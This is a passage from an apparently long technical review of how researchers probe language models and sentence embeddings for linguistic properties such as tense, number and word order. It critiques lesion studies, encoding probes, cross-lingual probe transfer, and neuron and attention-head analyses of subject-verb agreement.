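The lesion was so severe that these drops are hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Qwen's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than random guessing would. Almost any linguistic property would probably become harder to read from such a model.

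Disabling random weights would show how much of the loss is specific to the chosen weights. The paper describes this control for the brain predictions but not for the probes. It also proposes varying the share of disabled weights and comparing lesions that harm the model's predictions equally. The researchers made milder lesions too, by disabling weights that mattered mainly for one language, but they report no probing results for those.

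The labels of the translated French and Chinese sentences are somewhat uncertain. Sentence length is the only property for which the paper explains how it recalculated the labels, using the number of tokens in the new language. If any labels for tree depth or top constituents still reflect the English sentence, they could be wrong for the translation. Such errors would affect the intact and damaged models alike, so a drop within one language is more trustworthy than a difference between languages.

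The lesion study changes the model and observes what a probe can read, whereas amnesic probing changes the encoded information and observes the model's output. The lesion study can therefore identify weights that the model needs to produce readable information, but it can't show whether the model uses that information.

### Rebuilding vectors from linguistic features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turn the probe around. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's token vectors from known features of the text. For BERT, the features include fastText word vectors and a group of syntactic features, such as part of speech, grammatical relation and tree depth. The error measure is the share of variance that the regression fails to explain:

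unexplained variance = 1 − R²

In one test, researchers leave out one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the error rises. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the error is 0.40 with all the features, 0.45 without syntax and 0.60 without word vectors. Syntax reduces the error by 0.05 beyond what the word vectors explain, and the word vectors reduce it by 0.20 beyond what syntax explains. Accuracies on two probing tasks can't be compared in this way.

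In BERT and two speech models, each group contributed something the other did not, and word vectors contributed more than syntax. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the words provide. However, their syntactic group also includes the word's position and the number of words in the sentence. BERT's token vectors contain a position signal from the start, so part of the "syntactic" contribution may have little to do with grammar. Testing position and length as a separate group would show how much of the contribution comes from them.

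Their speech experiments show that a feature can be readable but contribute very little. In the top layers of a model trained to identify speakers, a normal probe could still recognise speech sounds with some accuracy, but information about those sounds explained almost none of the variance. Shen and colleagues point out that the method only measures associations, so a large contribution does not prove that the model uses a feature either.

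### Tests for a finished sentence embedding

Projection can remove a property from a sentence embedding as easily as from a token vector, but the embedding produces no next-word prediction, so researchers need another outcome to measure. An encoding probe can be applied directly because it doesn't need a next-word prediction. It predicts the whole embedding from features such as length, tense, tree depth and a bag of vectors. Ravichander and colleagues' method also works, but it requires retraining the encoder.

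For search and clustering, the natural outcome is similarity. If s and t are two sentence embeddings and w is a direction of length one, removing w from both changes their dot product to

s′·t′ = s·t − (w·s)(w·t)

A property can therefore be easy for a probe to detect and still have little effect on search. Suppose that all embeddings have length one, and that past-tense sentences have the value 0.1 along w and present-tense ones −0.1. A probe could separate the tenses perfectly, but the tense direction adds only 0.01 to the similarity of two sentences with the same tense and subtracts 0.01 when the tenses differ.

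In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on ten embedding models, including three sizes of multilingual E5. They used LEACE to remove information about a text's language or source from its embedding, then measured the effect on search and clustering. One of their collections contains summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. In E5, the main axis of variation among the German and French summaries separated the two languages almost exactly.

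In one multilingual search test, removing language information from the embeddings raised the share of texts whose nearest neighbour was the correct match from 0.18 to 0.83. Language therefore strongly influenced which texts counted as similar, as well as being readable from the embeddings. Performance on a standard retrieval benchmark did not fall, so the removal seems to have done little other harm.

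Fan and colleagues' procedure would also work for tense, although they did not use it to remove grammatical properties. A researcher could remove the tense direction from E5's embeddings and measure the change in search results and in the similarity between "The dogs barked" and "The dogs bark". Random directions would again provide a baseline. Kumar and colleagues' objection would still apply. News reports and stories use the past tense more than instructions do, so removing tense might also remove some information about the type of text. Balancing the tenses within each type of text before calculating the direction would reduce this problem.

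Similarity is the wrong outcome to measure when someone trains a classifier on the embeddings, for example to sort customer messages. Like a probe, the classifier can give a large weight to a direction that barely affects similarity. Ravichander and colleagues accept that ordinary probing is useful here, because it shows what information is available to the classifier. To test whether the classifier uses that information, researchers can remove the property from the embeddings and measure the classifier's accuracy.

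## Whether different languages encode a property in the same way

Suppose one probe predicts tense from a model's English embeddings with 90% accuracy, and another does equally well on its Spanish embeddings. The model may encode tense in the same way in both languages, or in two unrelated ways that are equally easy to decode. The results of X-Probe, RuSentEval and IndicSentEval can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each language.

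A stronger test is to train a probe to distinguish past from present tense in English sentences, then apply it to Spanish without changing its weights. If the probe still works, the features it uses to separate the tenses in the English vectors must also separate them in the Spanish ones.

### Applying a probe to a new language

In a toy model, English sentences with a singular subject have the embedding (−1, 0) and those with a plural subject have (1, 0). A probe trained on them predicts "plural" when the first number is above zero. The table shows how this probe would do on three possible arrangements of the Spanish embeddings. "Centring" means subtracting each language's average embedding from the embeddings of all its sentences.

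| Spanish singular | Spanish plural | Accuracy of the English probe | Accuracy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 3) | (4, 3) | 50% | 100% |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 1) | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, both languages encode number along the same direction, but all the Spanish vectors are shifted by 3, so the probe classifies every Spanish sentence as plural. Spanish uses a different direction only in the third row. A probe can therefore fail to transfer either because the vectors are shifted or because the direction differs. A shift is a likely explanation in models such as E5, whose embeddings Fan and colleagues found to strongly reflect a text's language.

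Centring removes such a shift, provided both languages have the same mix of classes. If 90% of the Spanish sentences were plural, their average would contain information about number. Another option is to measure AUROC, which stays the same when all of a language's scores move by the same amount.

A probe can also transfer between languages merely because they share a spelling pattern. English, French and Spanish all form many plurals with "-s", so a probe could learn to detect that ending in English and then find it in Spanish. Italian plurals such as "libri" ("books") would be a better test because they do not end in "-s".

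### The Blackbird puzzles

Paola Merlo, Vivi Nastase and their colleagues have tested transfer between languages on sentence embeddings, using sentences from a set of grammar puzzles. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzles, which are modelled on Raven's matrices, intelligence tests in which a person finds the missing picture in a pattern. Each puzzle gives seven sentences, and the solver has to choose the eighth. One begins with "The computer with the program is broken" and "The computers with the program are broken", and later sentences add a second phrase, "of the experiment". The correct answer is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken." Some wrong answers have a verb that disagrees with the subject, while others are grammatical but break the sequence.

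The sentences have a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb. Each noun can be singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 patterns.

Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, tested whether a network can detect a sentence's pattern from its embedding. They took the start marker's vector from ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, and arranged its 768 numbers in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns. A small network scanned the grid with 15-by-15 filters, compressed the result to five numbers, and expanded these into a new vector. Training moved this vector towards a different sentence with the same pattern and away from sentences with other patterns. The network picked the matching sentence from seven candidates with an F1 score of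 0.997.

To locate this information in the vector, Nastase and Merlo built a restricted version in which each filter output can affect only one of the five numbers. The F1 score fell only to 0.977. They then compared the filter outputs for patterns that differ in one respect, such as the number of one noun. Of the 240 outputs, 83 did not differ between any of these patterns. The largest differences came from the bottom of the grid, many of them from the last two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers. Nastase and Merlo conclude that specific regions of the embedding encode the phrases.

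The experiment identifies 48 numbers that one trained network used, but other parts of the vector may contain the same information. Deleting those numbers and retraining the network would test this. The grid may also be unreliable for locating the information, because the order of the numbers in an embedding is arbitrary. The finding would be much stronger if the same 48 numbers stood out after the researchers shuffled the 768 positions and rebuilt the grid.

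Merlo and colleagues repeated the compression with averaged token vectors and trained a separate network for each of four languages. The F1 scores were 0.959 in English, 0.951 in French, 0.917 in Italian and 0.896 in Romanian. In the French network, changing one of the five numbers made it confuse patterns that differ in whether the last noun is singular or plural. Changing either of two others made it confuse singular and plural subjects.

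These similar scores show how little equal accuracy can mean. Google trained the ELECTRA model used in these experiments on English books and Wikipedia, so it is unlikely to have learned much French grammar, let alone Romanian. The network may instead have learned to recognise particular phrases, since the sentences recombine a limited stock of phrases and a random split puts many of the same ones in both the training and the test data.

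### Transfer between four languages

*Exploring syntactic information in sentence embeddings through multilingual subject-verb agreement* (Nastase, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used the same four languages for the transfer test. Native or near-native speakers closely translated French sentences into the other languages, so the sets share sentence patterns. Using the start marker's vector, the network was trained on 2,576 examples in one language and then tested on matching patterns in the others.

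The system did well in the language it was trained on, but this transferred very little to other languages, and the only visible effect was a slight one from Italian to French. Training on all four languages together gave worse results than training on each one alone. In a plot of the five-number codes, sentences with the same pattern formed clusters, but each language had its own clusters. Nastase and colleagues conclude that multilingual models encode syntax through shallow, language-specific clues and do not share grammatical structure even between closely related languages.

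The choice of model undermines this conclusion. Nastase and colleagues treat ELECTRA as multilingual, but it is an English model, and there is no reason to expect it to represent French and Italian grammar in the same way. If the network recognises individual phrases, as the earlier scores suggest, what it learned in one language would not help it in another anyway.

The separate clusters are weak evidence too. Each training example compares sentences from one language, so training never rewards the network for giving a French sentence and an Italian one similar codes. The researchers also did not centre the languages, so a simple shift between them could have blocked the transfer. Repeating the experiment with XLM-R or E5, with and without centring, would test the hypothesis much better.

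### Probing for the type of language

*Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders* (Choenni and Shutova, 2022) applies probes across languages to properties that describe a whole language, such as whether the verb normally comes before the object. Every Spanish sentence gets the label "verb before object", even if it has no object. The labels for the 25 properties come from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database compiled by linguists.

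They trained each probe on one language from each of seven related pairs (Russian, Danish, Czech, Portuguese, Hindi, Macedonian and Italian) and tested it on the other language from each pair (Ukrainian, Swedish, Polish, Spanish, Marathi, Bulgarian and French). Each language had 10,000 sentences, and the probe was a neural network with 100 hidden units. The models were LASER, mBERT, XLM-R and XLM, an older Facebook encoder trained partly by filling in hidden words in a sentence shown with its translation. All except LASER used mean pooling.

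The table gives some of the top-layer results. Scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The baseline always predicts the most common class.

| Property | Baseline | LASER | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of object and verb | 0.462 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.999 |
| Order of adjective and noun | 0.416 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.998 |
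| Order of subject and verb | 0.363 | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.449 | 0.368 |
| Type of definite article | 0.199 | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.997 |
| Irregular stems for tense or aspect, as in "go" and "went" | 0.400 | 0.456 | 0.940 | 0.646 | 0.978 |

The scores were highest in the first two layers of LASER and XLM and fell steadily from the third, but stayed about the same throughout mBERT and XLM-R. Choenni and Shutova attribute the difference to training. LASER and XLM learned from translations, which encourages similar representations across languages, while mBERT and XLM-R needed information about the language to predict hidden words. In plots of the top layers, the languages merge in LASER and XLM but occupy separate regions in mBERT and XLM-R. Centring would therefore probably help a transferred tense probe most in mBERT and XLM-R.

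### Recognising the family instead of the grammar

The near-perfect scores on word order may not show that the probes detect word order, since a probe could get them by recognising a script. Marathi is the only test language that puts the object before the verb, Hindi is the only training language that does, and the two share a script. The baseline matches this split. Always answering "verb first" gives an F1 score of 12/13 for the six European languages and 0 for Marathi, for an average of 0.462. Three other word-order properties have exactly the same baseline and also set Marathi apart, so a probe could solve all four tasks by recognising the script. The order of adjective and noun similarly separates Spanish and French from the other five languages.

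To check for this problem, Choenni and Shutova replaced each test language's closest relative in the training data with German and retrained the probes on XLM. For the six European languages, the probes still succeeded on 48 of the 60 tasks they had solved before. But most of these languages still had a fairly close relative in the training data. French had Portuguese, Polish had Russian, and Swedish had the newly added German. Only Marathi had no member of its own branch left, and its probe failed on all three tasks.

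Choenni and Shutova also point to cases where the probe did more than copy the label of the nearest relative. With LASER and mBERT, for example, it usually predicted the order of subject and verb in French correctly, although Italian has a different label. The probe could still have relied on a resemblance between French and another training language.

Researchers could check this with a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, giving each pair of languages an arbitrary label and training the same probes. With only seven training languages and hundreds of dimensions, a probe can probably separate the languages under almost any labelling. If the arbitrary labels transferred from Hindi to Marathi as well as word order does, the original scores would show only that related languages have similar vectors.

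### Subtracting one language from another

Choenni and Shutova then used centring, which subtracts each language's average embedding from its sentence embeddings, to find out where mBERT and XLM-R store these properties. When they applied the same probe without retraining it, average accuracy on object and verb order fell from 100% to 58% in mBERT and 50% in XLM-R. The probe had evidently relied on a component that all the sentences of a language share.

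Next, they subtracted the average Spanish embedding from the sentence embeddings of every other language. Accuracy tended to fall for languages that share the probed property with Spanish and mostly stayed the same for the others. They conclude that the models encode such properties jointly across languages.

This pattern would appear even without joint encoding. Subtracting one fixed vector moves all the sentences by the same amount, away from the class the probe assigns to Spanish. Suppose the probe's score is about 2 for languages that put the verb before the object and −2 for those that put the object first, with the boundary at 0. Subtracting the Spanish average lowers every score by 2. French scores drop to the boundary, where the probe's predictions become unreliable, while Marathi scores drop to −4 and are still classified correctly. The same would happen with arbitrary labels, as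 long as the probe could separate the languages.

One of their observations fits this explanation. When the probe gave Spanish the wrong label, subtraction harmed the languages for which that label was correct.

### Shared agreement neurons

Other researchers have looked for shared grammar in the token vectors and components of multilingual models. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for dependency trees to mBERT. According to Choenni and Shutova, the probe could recover syntax in languages it had not been trained on, which suggests that mBERT encodes grammatical relations in partly the same way across languages.

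Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, object that such probes show only a correlation. A model can label grammatical relations well without information about word order. They therefore intervened on individual neurons in mBERT and the decoder XGLM, using sentences in English and related languages, mainly French, German and Dutch.

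For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they calculated

y = p(observe) / p(observes)

which is below 1 if the model prefers the correct singular verb. They then gave one neuron the value it has for "The doctors near the cars", left the other neurons alone and recalculated y. The neuron's effect is the relative change:

effect = y after / y before − 1

If y rises from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, the effect is 1.

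For each language and sentence type, Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement. The lists for different languages overlapped significantly more than chance would predict in XGLM, but most did not in mBERT. Two random lists of 30 from mBERT's 9,984 neurons would share at least one neuron only 8.6% of the time. Even in XGLM, most of the agreement neurons were specific to one language. The layers with the largest effects were similar across languages in both models, but less so across separate BERT-style models trained on one language each.

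The subject and verb each had to be a single token, which limited the test to common words in well-resourced languages. Mueller and colleagues chose similar languages, reasoning that neurons not shared among these are unlikely to be shared among less similar ones.

### Shared directions and attention heads

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found closer agreement between English and Spanish. In their case study, the grammatical number of the subject lies along a single direction that is the same for both languages. A probe trained on one language should therefore work on the other, apart from a possible shift.

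Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended this kind of research to 29 languages and decoders from five families: BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They studied attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. Their prompts ask for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". They ran a model on the same prompt with a different pronoun, replaced the output of one head with its output for "she", and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards "speaks":

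recovery = (D patched − D other) / (D she − D other)

D is the model's score for the correct ending minus its score for the competing one. It is measured with the original pronoun ("she"), with the other pronoun ("other"), and with the other pronoun after the replacement ("patched"). If the three values are 4, −2 and 1, the head recovers (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

Doing this for every head gives a map of importance for each language, and Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps within each model. The 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject had clearly similar maps. To include four languages whose verbs do not, Gidi and colleagues used a simpler measure, the rise in the score of the correct form. On this measure, the maps of the four had little in common with those of the 24 or with one another. English fell in between, and its map was closer to those of the 24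 when the test involved the third-person "-s".

Noise may explain part of this contrast. Where the verb form stays the same, as in English without the "-s", changing the pronoun may have little effect on the model's prediction, so the maps would contain less signal and correlate less with any other map. Comparing two maps of the same language, each made from half of the prompts, would show how high a correlation is possible.

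Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages divide their attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. A score that high is easy to reach with only three categories. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which they present as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

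Using the same prompt format for every language makes the languages easier to compare, but it may make the models process them more similarly than they would in ordinary text. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for natural sentences.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the units. A decoder has far fewer attention heads than neurons, so two languages are more likely to share a head than a neuron. One head can also write grammatical number along different directions for different languages, in which case the languages would share the head but use different neurons.

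Conversely, two languages could use exactly the same direction and share only one or two of the 30 neurons with the largest effects. If the direction spreads its weight evenly over 768 neurons, small random differences determine which 30 make each language's list, and the expected overlap is only 30 × 30 / 768 ≈ 1.2 neurons. This could explain why Chi and colleagues found shared relations in mBERT even though the neuron test found no shared neurons there. The two tests also differ in what they measure, since the structural probe measures what is readable and the neuron test measures what affects the choice of verb.

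Whether languages share an encoding may also depend on the type of model. Most of the evidence for shared agreement mechanisms comes from decoders, while mBERT is an encoder. Mueller and colleagues suggest that predicting words from left to right leads to a different representation of agreement than filling in blanks. But XGLM, a decoder, is also larger than mBERT and was trained on different data, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the training task.

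Pooling adds a complication because it mixes the subject's number with everything else in the sentence. The studies of neurons and heads avoid this by measuring the effect on the verb at the point where the model predicts it. With mean pooling, suppose every word marked plural adds 1 along a shared direction and all other words add 0. In "las casas blancas brillaron", all four words are marked plural, so the mean is 1. In the English translation, "the white houses shone", only "houses" is, so the mean is 0.25. Singular versions of both sentences score 0.

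A probe trained on English would have its boundary at about 0.125 and classify the Spanish sentences correctly, but one trained on Spanish would have its boundary at 0.5 and classify every English sentence as singular. Transfer would therefore work only from English to Spanish, although both languages encode number identically in their tokens. Centring would fix this example, but in real data noise would more easily obscure the smaller English gap.

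A direct test would use one multilingual encoder and translated sentences balanced for tense and number. Researchers would train probes on each language and test them on all the others. They would repeat this at every layer, with first-token and mean pooling, before and after centring. Also probing the token vectors of the subject and verb would show whether any failure to transfer comes from the model or from the pooling.
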